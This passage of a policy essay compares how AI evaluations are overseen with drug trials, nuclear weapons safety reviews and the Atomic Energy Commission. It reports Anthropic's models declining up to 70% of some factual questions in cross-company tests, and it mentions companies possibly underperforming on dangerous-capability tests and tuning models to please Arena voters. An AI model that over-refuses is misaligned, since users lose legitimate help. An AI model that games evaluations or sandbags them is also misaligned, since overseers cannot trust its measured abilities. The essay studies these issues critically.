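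No one can calculate an AI equivalent of the 94% and 51% figures, because no outsider has a complete list of the tests that companies ran. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. Arena, an organisation that ranks AI models by popular vote, has the closest equivalent to the FDA's files, because it keeps scores that the public never sees.

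Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a website where anyone can ask a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a score for each model. A model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57% of their contests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many versions privately and released only the best. It identified 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before the company launched its Llama 4 models.

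Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the models are equally good, because each score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of a model without telling Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions raised the expected score by about 50 points.

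Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. This is correct, and with margins that wide, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a company can exploit this chance variation. If it submitted 27 identical copies, the highest score would be roughly 20 points too high on average, until new votes corrected it.

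Arena also objected that Singh and colleagues had simply assumed how much the simulated versions would differ, which determined the size of the gain. It put the real bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrived. Any lasting gain must then come from a model that voters really prefer, and Arena thinks helping companies find such models is good. This is a fair answer to the charge of statistical bias, but it does not address Singh and colleagues' other concern, that a company could tune a model to please Arena's voters without improving it in general. They also noted that nothing guaranteed the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

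The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and inferred that only favoured companies knew they could run them. Arena said the option was open to everyone. Most of the lead researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and Arena depends on those companies to supply models.

Arena's rules of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, deal with some of these problems. Arena marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release, and it removes a model released early on the site if the final version differs. These rules reduce the effect of luck on published scores, but companies may still test several versions in private and withdraw them without making their scores public. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on private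 versions and permanent publication of every score.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

A company can also pay for the test used to evaluate its product. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult unpublished mathematics problems created by the research organisation Epoch AI. Earlier models had scored less than 2%. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that OpenAI had paid for the test, and that Epoch AI had not disclosed this until the day of the o3 announcement.

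According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems for the test, owned them, and could see nearly all the problems and solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many did not know. Most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to a post described by The Decoder.

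OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, defended the arrangement by saying that a set of problems OpenAI could not see would allow an independent check. Epoch AI, however, stated that it was still finalising a set of 50, and that OpenAI would get the problems but not the solutions. The check was therefore not complete when OpenAI published its score.

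Later results are somewhat reassuring. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 hardest problems in at least one of two attempts. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48, but five of the eight were among the 20 it could not see. If access had helped, more of the solved problems would likely have come from the 28. But the numbers are small and concern a later model, so they do not show how o3 got its score.

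The test also had a fault unrelated to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems and released a new version in June 2026. It also discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access to some problems. Disclosure has improved, but one of the companies being tested still has answers that its competitors lack.

### What AI evaluations lack

Both disputes were about how capable a model was, and companies want high scores on capability tests. On a test of whether a model could help make a weapon, they would usually prefer a low score, which they might get by not trying hard to bring out the model's abilities. A drug regulator would deal with this by agreeing on the method beforehand, and would have three other advantages.

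AI safety testing lacks the agreed endpoints used in drug trials. A drug company and the FDA can settle in advance how much a drug must improve a depression score, but AI developers have no comparable agreement on how often a model may fail a safety test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting test results in a standard form, does not judge whether a score is good enough, because the answer varies with the law and the use. Many safety tests also measure surrogates, which stand in for the outcome that matters. A model's refusal of dangerous requests in a test may predict what happens when determined people use it for months, but surrogates can mislead. Cardiologists expected drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack to save lives, and a trial found that some of these drugs increased deaths.

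Second, a drug stays the same after approval, but a company can change an AI model's training, instructions or surrounding software while keeping the model's name. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, so they propose that its conclusions expire when the conditions they depend on change.

Third, a drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a drug. US developers can release a frontier AI model without such approval, though some states require them to publish safety documents. A government that cannot refuse approval has less leverage to obtain a complete list of tests or the raw data. Repeating a test on a public model does cost far less than repeating a drug trial, which is AI's one advantage here.

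### Registering AI evaluations in advance

Several groups have proposed registering AI tests in advance. *PREP-Eval v1.0* describes a protocol in which evaluators plan and register a test before running it, so readers can see whether the goals changed later. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template in which researchers specify the exact model, settings and wording of the instructions, and disclose their trial runs. These details matter because a researcher who tries 20 wordings and reports one is doing much the same as a company that tests 20 versions of a model and reports one.

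*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the idea to tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. Before deciding whether to release the model, companies would register the types of harm, the failure rate the test could detect and the rule for acting on the result. The detectable failure rate is important because a test that finds no failures doesn't rule out a low failure rate. If testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level, so as many as 10,000 out of a million similar requests might succeed.

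None of this is a working system like the one in medicine. In June 2026, *Evaluation Cards* described plans to link to registration records "once such systems are implemented". It also warned that companies might present complete documentation as proof of good testing. *Reproducibility* (2025) found that AI conferences and journals did not require registration and argued that they should.

Registering some safety research is also open to an objection that did not apply to antidepressant trials. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* points out that a public register could draw attention to dangerous experiments, and that researchers should not have to publish hazardous results just because they registered the work. If they registered an experiment and then published nothing, people might draw conclusions from the missing results. A confidential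 register could avoid most of these problems, and it would have a precedent in the FDA, which receives protocols that it does not publish.

Finding someone who can enforce registration is harder. Medical journals could require it because drug companies wanted their trials published where doctors would read them. A conference could require the same of academic AI researchers. But a frontier lab publishes its system cards on its own website, so no editor can reject them.

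## Nuclear weapons laboratories: safety research behind classification

The US government owns the country's nuclear weapons, pays the scientists who study them and decides who may read their work. Nobody sells warheads to the public, so the commercial motive in the earlier cases is largely missing. But the government was still slow to act on safety warnings. In 1974 engineers at one of its laboratories warned that a crash or fire might set off some of the nuclear weapons carried by aircraft. The missile that came to worry them most stayed on alert bombers until 1990.

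### Three laboratories and one secrecy law

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Livermore, in California, design the nuclear explosives and have competed for the work since the 1950s. Sandia, based in Albuquerque, engineers the other parts, including the electrical systems that arm and fire a weapon. The laboratories belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, until 1975. They later came under the Department of Energy, which now runs them through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The armed forces keep and operate the finished weapons.

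Private contractors manage the laboratories, so companies as well as the state have an interest in them. Donnell (2011) writes in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that a subsidiary of Lockheed Martin, which also makes missiles, is responsible for Sandia.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the 1954 act that replaced it, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, whereas most other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The government has argued that the rule also covers information produced by private citizens. In 1979 it persuaded a court to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

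Because the work is classified, a weapons scientist who finds a fault cannot report it in an open journal. An outside scientist who wants to see the data needs the government to grant a security clearance and an official reason for access.

### One-point safety

In most warheads, a shell of conventional explosive surrounds a plutonium core called the pit. To cause a nuclear explosion, the shell has to go off almost simultaneously on all sides, so that it squeezes the pit evenly. In a crash, a blow or a fragment would more likely set off the shell at one point. A weapon is one-point safe if a detonation at one point would almost certainly not cause a nuclear explosion.

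The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) gives the exact standard, which Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official, issued in 1968. If the explosive detonates at any one point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The design of the explosive and the pit must ensure this without a separate safety device.

The earlier standard included the four-pound limit but no probability, so it could be interpreted generously. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recalls a weapon with about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a nuclear yield if a detonation started at one particular point. The chance of a detonation starting there was perhaps another 1 in 1,000, and multiplying the two gave one in a million. The same weapon would fail Walske's standard by a factor of a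 thousand, because its one-in-a-million limit applies once a detonation has begun, wherever it begins. Stevens, who led Sandia's weapon safety department, distrusted such multiplication because an error in either guess carries through to the result.

Two accidents had made the subject urgent. In January 1966 a B-52 bomber collided with a refuelling aircraft over Palomares, in southern Spain. The conventional explosive in two of its four hydrogen bombs detonated when the bombs hit the ground, scattering plutonium. Crews removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation, and it took until April to recover a bomb that had fallen into the sea. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the ice near Thule, in Greenland, where the explosive in all four bombs detonated. After that the Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air.

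None of the six detonations caused a nuclear explosion. This was reassuring but far from proof that the standard had been met, because six trials without a failure are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 39%. The laboratories had to rely on their own experiments and calculations, which outsiders could not check, and some of the calculations were wrong. By 1990 faster computers could model a detonation in three dimensions instead of two. The new results showed that some warheads in service had a greater risk of unintended nuclear detonation than the laboratories had believed.

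### Safer switches

One-point safety does not help if a weapon's own electrical system fires all the detonators together, as it would in war. A fire might cause this by melting insulation and sending current down the wrong wire.

Walske also set limits for this danger, after noticing that the military had asked for a one-in-a-million chance of premature detonation without specifying whether that meant per weapon, per year or per accident. If it meant per weapon, a stockpile of about 10,000 weapons would have roughly a 1 in 100 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. Walske's new limit for normal conditions was one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, which reduces the chance for 10,000 weapons to 1 in 100,000. The limit for each accident was one in a million.

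By 1972 Sandia had a design intended to meet the accident limit. It put the parts needed for detonation inside a barrier that kept out stray electricity. Power could get in only through two switches, called strong links. One needed a coded signal from the operator, and the other responded to conditions that occur only in use, such as the motion of a falling bomb. The engineers were confident that each would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand, so both should fail in fewer than one in a million, provided that their failures were independent. To guard against extreme heat, they added a weak link, a part needed for detonation that would break before the strong links did.

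Sandia's managers had not always welcomed this kind of work. In the mid-1960s Tom Brumleve, an engineer at Sandia's Livermore site, wrote a memorandum, "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", which pointed out that far more staff assessed whether weapons would work than whether they were safe. Managers recalled the memorandum and kept a single copy on file. His department manager, Bob Peurifoy, declined to approve a later version for publication because he thought the evidence did not support its conclusions. But a vice-president circulated it to selected reviewers and invited Brumleve to a meeting on safety in February 1968. Sandia set up a weapon safety department that year. Stevens thought the memorandum unfair to Sandia and defended the recall, though he admitted that others could call it suppression.

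### The campaign to modify older weapons

Peurifoy became Sandia's most persistent advocate of the new switches. As director of weapon development from 1973, he concluded that many older bombs were unsafe in a fire or crash and proposed fitting them with the new system. When his team briefed Sandia's leaders in February 1974, some objected that a refit would imply Sandia had made mistakes. They also argued that new weapons would replace the old ones and that the money would be better spent on research.

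That November, Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, sent the warning in writing to the Atomic Energy Commission. He recommended retiring or refitting seven types of weapon and replacing four others. In the meantime, he wanted officials to tell the Secretary of Defense about the risk and to keep the weapons on alert only if national security absolutely required it. The government responded by ordering detailed studies of each weapon.

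Sandia's engineers also showed visitors circuit boards burned in tests, to illustrate that charred insulation can conduct electricity. By 1990 they had briefed about 5,000 people. The new switches entered service in 1977 on a new bomb, but the government did not begin modifying older weapons until 1984. A presidential task group called the delay "distressing".

The military resisted partly because a weapon has to work when ordered, and every safety device is another part that could fail. Safety measures could also reduce a weapon's power. The laboratories had developed an insensitive explosive that was much less likely to detonate in a crash but had only about two-thirds as much energy per pound. To use it in the Trident II missile, the Navy would have had to accept smaller warheads, about 10% less range, or seven warheads instead of eight. The laboratories could estimate the risks, but deciding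 how much military capability to give up was a political judgement.

The argument about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers on runway alert, was harder to justify. Sandia feared that a fire aboard a parked bomber, or another aircraft crashing into it, could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. In 1980 a loaded B-52 caught fire at an air base in North Dakota, but the wind blew the flames away from its missiles. Sandia wrote to the Department of Energy about the SRAM-A in 1988 and 1989 but received no answer to either letter.

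Defence officials wanted an estimate of the probability of an accident. The Department of Energy had long replied that nobody could calculate one because the old hardware behaved too unpredictably in a fire. The impasse kept the missile on alert. A joint study finally attempted the calculation in 1990, and its findings supported Sandia.

Senator John Glenn had already heard about the problem on a visit to Sandia in April 1989 and promised to raise it with the Secretary of Energy. The laboratory directors expressed concern to Congress in spring 1990, and *The Washington Post* reported the dispute that May. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missiles off alert in June. Stevens called it "nonsensical" to credit the directors and attributed the result to persistence, luck and a leak. He was a participant, and Sandia marked his history for internal use only, but the letters and dates he gives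 support his account of the delay.

### The Drell panel

In June 1990 the House and Senate Armed Services Committees asked three physicists with access to classified information to review the safety of the whole stockpile. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired the panel, which also included Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate at Berkeley, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore. The panel published most of its report that December and put its findings on individual weapons in a classified section.

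The panel found that serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade after officials learned of them. Only about half of the weapons had the new electrical system, and a quarter had the insensitive explosive. The panel also found a built-in conflict of interest in the existing safety reviews, because the armed service that would use a weapon chaired the review groups and most members usually reported to that service. An officer who delayed a weapon could damage his career.

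The panel recommended that in any dispute, those in favour of a weapon should have to prove it safe, instead of "being satisfied with lack of evidence that it is unsafe". This reversed the rule that Robert Kehoe had secured for leaded petrol. The panel also wanted every weapon to have a permanent "red team" that would look for faults and could take unresolved disputes to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. Los Alamos and Livermore would each lead the review of the other's designs.

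Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, was less alarmed. His *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, written in 1990 at the request of another House committee chairman, called the weapons' record on accidental nuclear explosions "perfect". The panel accepted the record but thought it depended partly on luck. The government could remove much of the danger by retiring old weapons. A few years later, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group that usually criticises the laboratories, judged that retirements and other changes had mostly resolved the panel's concerns.

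### Substitutes for open criticism

The government had several ways to get a second opinion without publishing anything. The simplest, available since 1960, was to let any member of a weapon safety study group add a minority view to the group's report. Stevens counts about 50 minority views in the first 15 years, more than 90% of them from the civilian member. One concerned whether a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with the launch circuits of a Polaris submarine missile. The two military members shared the concern but withdrew their support after the Navy promised changes. The civilian member, Dick Shay, kept his objection and arranged a demonstration, and the Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars.

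Rival laboratories can review each other's work more deeply because they have the same expertise and computer models, and competition gives each a reason to find the other's mistakes. Competition can also make them hostile. In 1967 Bob Reed of Sandia objected to Livermore's plan to disable a safety feature on a test device before lowering it down a shaft. Livermore had to postpone the test, and its test director tried to have Reed removed from safety studies. Sandia refused, but a reviewer with a less supportive employer might have kept quiet the next time.

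A National Academies committee reported in 2015 that peer review at the laboratories was generally healthy, but that competition to design complete weapons had largely disappeared since the Cold War. The Academies are private bodies that advise the government. They can appoint experts from outside the laboratories, but those experts still need clearances to see weapon designs.

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992. Since the mid-1990s, the three laboratory directors have reported every year on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable and whether a new test is necessary. A 2002 law requires the Secretaries of Defense and Energy to pass these reports to the president unchanged. This requirement matters because in 1989 military officers working for the two departments opposed an attempt by Sandia's staff to warn the president about the SRAM-A in the annual safety report.

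JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances, has advised the US government since about 1960. Its members spend part of each summer studying questions from agencies, and MITRE, a non-profit company, manages their contracts. Because they have university jobs to return to, a weapons agency cannot end their careers. However, they see only the information the agency gives them, and the agency can keep their reports secret.

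### How long a plutonium pit lasts

The best public test of these reviews concerns the pits. Plutonium's radioactive decay damages its structure and leaves helium inside it. If ageing stopped warheads from working, the government would need a factory to replace the pits. The NNSA wanted one that could make 125 a year. Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2006), a campaign group opposed to the plan, pointed out that the agency had previously assumed that pits would last 45 years.

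Los Alamos and Livermore studied the question by measuring old plutonium, running computer simulations, and re-examining past nuclear tests that had used pits of different ages. To mimic plutonium older than any in the stockpile, they mixed in a faster-decaying plutonium isotope so that damage built up more quickly.

Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007), in *Pit Lifetime*, JASON's review of this work, explain how the laboratories turned the results into a number of years. Every design has a margin, M, which measures how far its expected performance exceeds the minimum needed. It also has an uncertainty, U, in that estimate. A pit reaches the end of its life when ageing has reduced M to the size of U. If ageing reduces the margin by a steady amount S each year and the uncertainty stays the same, the lifetime is

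*T = (M₀ − U₀) ÷ S*

where M₀ and U₀ are the values for a new pit. Suppose that M₀ is 2, U₀ is 1 and S is 0.002. The pit would last 500 years, and raising U₀ to 1.1 would reduce this only to 450. If M₀ were 1.2 instead, the same change in U₀ would cut the lifetime from 100 years to 50. A weapon with little margin therefore has no reliable lifetime, even if scientists understand ageing well, because so much depends on how they estimate the uncertainty. For such weapons, JASON recommended working on the margins as well as on ageing.

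Arms Control Wonk (2006) quotes the laboratories' own conclusion that most pits would last at least 85 years. JASON put the minimum for most types at more than 100 years and said there were ways to fix the rest. JASON did no experiments of its own. The laboratories briefed its members repeatedly between 2004 and 2006, and the members questioned the methods, checked the statistics and asked for further work. The laboratories' figure had already weakened the case for a large factory, and the review weakened it further. According to the NNSA, Congress had ordered the review, so the agency could not decide against having one.

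JASON returned to the subject in 2019, in a short letter that the NNSA sent to the Senate (NNSA 2020). JASON saw no impending problem but said that the laboratories had not given research on ageing enough priority since 2006. It also urged the government to restore pit production "as expeditiously as possible". The NNSA already planned to make at least 80 pits a year and used the letter to help justify that plan.

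The latest review, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes did not cast doubt on the weapons' present performance. JASON still supported having a production capability in case one became necessary. It warned that statistical analysis of old data was difficult and risky, and wanted rigorous outside review of such analysis before anyone based important decisions on it.

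Liang (2026) writes in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* that the slow aging of plutonium pits may complicate the NNSA's argument for rapid production, which includes a new plant provisionally priced at $25 billion. The agency released the two-page summary in August, more than four months after its date, but withheld the full report, so outsiders cannot check how JASON reached its conclusion.

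### Reviewers who depend on the sponsor

Cleared reviewers depend on the government for access, funding and often permission to publish. In March 2019 the Pentagon showed how easily it could withdraw funding from one such group, the JASON advisory panel. According to Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, the Pentagon had a general contract with MITRE to which any agency could add a JASON study. Three days before the contract expired, the Pentagon announced that it would not award a new one and offered to pay for a single study instead, which would have left other agencies with no simple way to hire JASON.

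The Pentagon said its requirements had changed, and the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOD Advisory Panel Disbanded* mentions reports that the Pentagon wanted to save money. No evidence has emerged that it was punishing JASON for a particular finding. According to FAS, members of Congress from both parties objected and asked for a permanent solution. The NNSA then funded JASON's work, paying $5 million for eight months and three studies, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019).

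After this rescue, JASON's survival depended on the agency whose plutonium research it was about to review. The letter calling for pit production came five months later. The timing looks bad, but the same letter criticised the agency's priorities, and JASON's 2026 findings were inconvenient for the agency's plans. Three reviews are too few to rule out influence, especially when most of the text is secret. The general contract was a better safeguard because under it JASON's survival did not depend on any one agency liking its conclusions.

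Even without pressure from a sponsor, there are few reviewers to choose from. AAAS (2007), a scientific society, assembled a panel on nuclear weapons that included three former laboratory directors and academics who often served on such committees. Drell, who led the 1990 panel, also co-wrote JASON's 2007 pit report. Such reviewers know what questions to ask, but they may share assumptions that none of them thinks to challenge.

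### Seismologists and the test ban

Outsiders did better when they could collect their own evidence. An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the Earth, and a university seismologist can record them from another continent without a security clearance. From about 1960 the Pentagon paid for much of the research in seismology because it wanted to detect Soviet tests. It also paid for a worldwide network of about 120 stations whose records any scientist could obtain. The seismologists depended on Pentagon money, but they could publish, and others could check their results.

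This became important after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion with a formula of the form

*magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)*

where b is about 0.75 and a depends on the local rock. The rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the energy than the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. A Soviet test therefore registered roughly 0.35 higher than a Nevada test of the same size. Anyone who used the Nevada value of a would overestimate the yield almost threefold, and a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440.

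Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and other seismologists argued publicly that the government was not correcting enough for this. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to let university scientists put instruments near the Kazakh site. Two years later Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the measurements were consistent with Soviet compliance. But seismology could not show whether an American warhead was safe in a fire, because an unexploded weapon produces no seismic waves.

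AI has a similar divide. Hugging Face noticed the break-in by OpenAI's models, but a dangerous result from an unreleased model may leave no trace outside the company.

### Rival AI companies testing each other

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published results from safety tests of each other's public models, run with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as its own models or better. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. This kept their errors down, whereas OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and got more wrong.

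Each company therefore published some results that favoured its competitor, which makes the exercise more credible. Like the reviews between Los Alamos and Livermore, it used a rival's expertise, but it gave the reviewers much less access. The companies tested models through an interface similar to the one customers use, without seeing the weights or training data. Both had released newer models by the time they published. Participation was voluntary, and neither company had to fix anything the other found.

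Los Alamos and Livermore could share their designs because the government owned both. It could order them to cooperate, and Congress could send in its own panel. AI companies make money from the models they own, so they have trade secrets to protect from competitors, who are the people best able to review those models. The companies could also review each other leniently, since each would expect the same treatment in return and a bad result might bring regulation for both.

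Government ownership gave senior officials the power to order disclosure, but this helped little while they did not know what to ask for and the people between them and Sandia's engineers had reasons not to tell them. The secrecy was also stricter than at any AI company, because a weapons engineer could go to prison for publishing a safety finding, whereas an AI employee who does so may break a contract.

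In September 2026 Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies could review each other's models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some people thought this unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely. A more limited precedent dates from 1988, when American and Soviet teams each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site with instruments both governments had agreed on. Neither side had to reveal how its warhead worked. Companies could likewise test a rival's model without seeing its weights, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, though they would learn only about the version they were given.

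## The US Atomic Energy Commission: one agency promoting and judging nuclear power

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned the weapons laboratories, was also in charge of civilian nuclear power. Its five commissioners had to both help the industry grow and keep its reactors safe. The agency also paid for much of the research on radiation and reactor accidents, so scientists who thought it was underestimating a danger often depended on it for their jobs.

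### The dual mandate

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, mainly because it feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would get ahead. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, explain that electricity companies hesitated because reactors were expensive and an accident was possible. The AEC offered them subsidised research and seven years' free use of its nuclear fuel. It also wanted safety rules that would not deter them. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby said the great hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the industry at birth.

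To get a licence, a company submitted its own safety analysis. The AEC's regulatory staff reviewed it, as did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts. But the commissioners made the final decision, and in 1956 they let a group of companies start building an experimental reactor on Lake Erie despite the panel's reservations.

The two duties did not always conflict, since a bad accident could have destroyed the industry. Walker and Wellock credit the regulatory staff with imposing strict requirements that companies opposed. Hamblin is harsher, writing in *Thomas R. Wellock. Safe Enough?* (2023), a review of a history of reactor risk, that the AEC did little to impose safety standards and often gave in to the industry.

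The research budget is clearer evidence of a conflict. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, reports that the regulatory staff needed to know what would happen in an accident at the large new reactors, but a different division ran the research. Its director, Milton Shaw, was under pressure to develop the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. The regulators asked him for a study of designs that could withstand a melted core, and he ignored them. When money became tight, he protected the breeder's funding. Spending on the safety of ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, while companies were ordering dozens of these reactors.

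The AEC's licensing of reactors made its safety research harder to defend. Government budget officials asked why the agency needed to spend more on safety when it was already approving reactors as safe. Manufacturers also thought much of the research unnecessary.

### Gofman and Tamplin at Livermore

In 1963 the AEC assigned its Livermore laboratory to study how radioactive fallout affected people and the environment. John Gofman, a chemist and physician, ran the programme. He had been a student of Glenn Seaborg, by then the AEC's chairman. Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, led one of the research groups.

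In 1969 another scientist, Ernest Sternglass, claimed that fallout from nuclear tests had killed 375,000 American infants. Tamplin concluded that Sternglass had exaggerated the effect at least a hundredfold, but that fallout could still have caused as many as 4,000 infant deaths and 8,000 fetal deaths. John Totter, the head of the AEC's biology division, welcomed the criticism of Sternglass but asked Tamplin to take his own estimates out of the article and send them to a peer-reviewed technical journal. Peer review was a reasonable request, but Totter also wanted to avoid alarming the public. Tamplin refused, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the article.

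Gofman and Tamplin then turned to nuclear power. The government's limit for the average dose to the population was 170 millirem a year, somewhat more than people receive from natural sources. In October 1969 the two men estimated that this dose would cause 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year if every American received it throughout life. They wanted the limit cut by at least a factor of ten.

AEC staff objected that Gofman and Tamplin had extrapolated from the effects of high doses, and that small doses spread over many years might do less harm. They also said the whole country could never receive the maximum dose, because the limits applied at plant boundaries. One commissioner estimated that all the plants in operation, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra cancer a year.

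The second objection was correct about the likely harm. But Gofman and Tamplin had admitted that actual doses were far below the limit, and they objected to what the limit allowed. The AEC's regulatory staff had privately reached a similar view and was proposing even larger cuts to the limit, until the congressional committee that oversaw the agency blocked the cuts in early 1970.

The commissioners considered requiring laboratory scientists to clear their public statements with the AEC, but decided against it. A manager at Livermore nevertheless pressed Tamplin to change a conference paper. By July 1970, Tamplin had lost 11 of his 12 staff. The AEC blamed budget cuts, but Gofman had lost only two of his 12. Walker, the official historian of the agency that replaced the AEC, had full access to its files. He found no record of a formal decision to punish Tamplin, but concluded that the staff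 cut was retaliation. Walker was also critical of the two men and called their cancer estimates implausible. They had raised their figure to 32,000 cases, demanded that plants release no radioactivity, and accused their critics of lying.

In June 1971 the AEC proposed design targets that would in effect cut permitted releases about a hundredfold. Most plants could already meet these targets. The government had also responded to Gofman and Tamplin by asking the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence on radiation.

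The National Academies' *Summary and Recommendations*, from 1972, estimates that a dose of 170 millirem a year to the whole population would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths annually, most likely about 6,000. It calls this limit "unnecessarily high" because the country could have the benefits of nuclear power with far lower doses. The academy expected the industry to add less than about 1 millirem a year to the average American's dose if all went well. If risk is proportional to dose, that would mean at most about 35 deaths a year (6,000 ÷ 170).

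These figures are lower than Gofman and Tamplin's, but the gap is smaller than it looks because the academy counted deaths, while Gofman and Tamplin counted cases. If half of all cancers were fatal, their original 17,000 cases would mean 8,500 deaths, within the academy's range. Their later figure of 32,000 cases would mean 16,000 deaths, just above that range.

The AEC's staff had complained, correctly, that Gofman and Tamplin offered no new data. But the AEC could not control the argument, because the most important evidence came from survivors of the atomic bombs and patients who had received radiation treatment, and any competent group could reanalyse it. By contrast, the AEC and its contractors ran the main experiments on reactor accidents.

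### The emergency-cooling hearings

Nuclear fuel stays hot after a reactor shuts down because radioactive decay continues. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the fuel could melt. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melted core might break through the containment building, the structure meant to keep radioactivity in. Public safety therefore depended on an emergency system that would flood the core with water, and nobody had tested one in a working reactor.

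In late 1970 engineers in Idaho tested the idea on a model reactor with an electrically heated core nine inches long. When they let the water out through a break and injected more, steam pressure held the new water back, and about 90% of it escaped through the break without reaching the core. The model had one cooling loop and commercial reactors had two to four, so the test did not show that a real system would fail. But the computer models the AEC relied on had not predicted the result.

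Manufacturers said the metal tubes that hold the fuel would survive temperatures up to 2,700°F. But researchers at the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory also found that the tubes became brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or 35 minutes at 1,950°F. Brittle tubes could shatter and block the flow of water.

The AEC tried to keep the Idaho results quiet and at first withheld them even from its overseers in Congress. It was under pressure to approve plants faster, and opponents could have used the results to delay approval. The official leading its internal investigation learned that eight of the 12 researchers supporting the Idaho tests were about to lose their jobs for lack of money. *The Washington Post* reported the failed tests in May 1971, and the AEC issued temporary cooling rules the next month. After critics attacked the rules, the AEC agreed to hold public hearings.

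The hearings began in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) lists the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a group of 18 electricity companies, and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups. The Union of Concerned Scientists supplied the coalition's technical case. All members of the hearing board were AEC employees.

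Daniel Ford, an economist, and Henry Kendall, a physicist at MIT, led the union's work. They had no reactor to experiment on, so they used the AEC's internal documents and questioned its engineers under oath. In one memorandum, from June 1971, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar of the regulatory staff had warned that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough to provide a clear basis for licensing. Philip Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge engineer, named more than two dozen colleagues who shared his doubts about the rules. The AEC could dismiss Ford and Kendall as opponents of nuclear power more easily than it could dismiss people it paid to study the problem.

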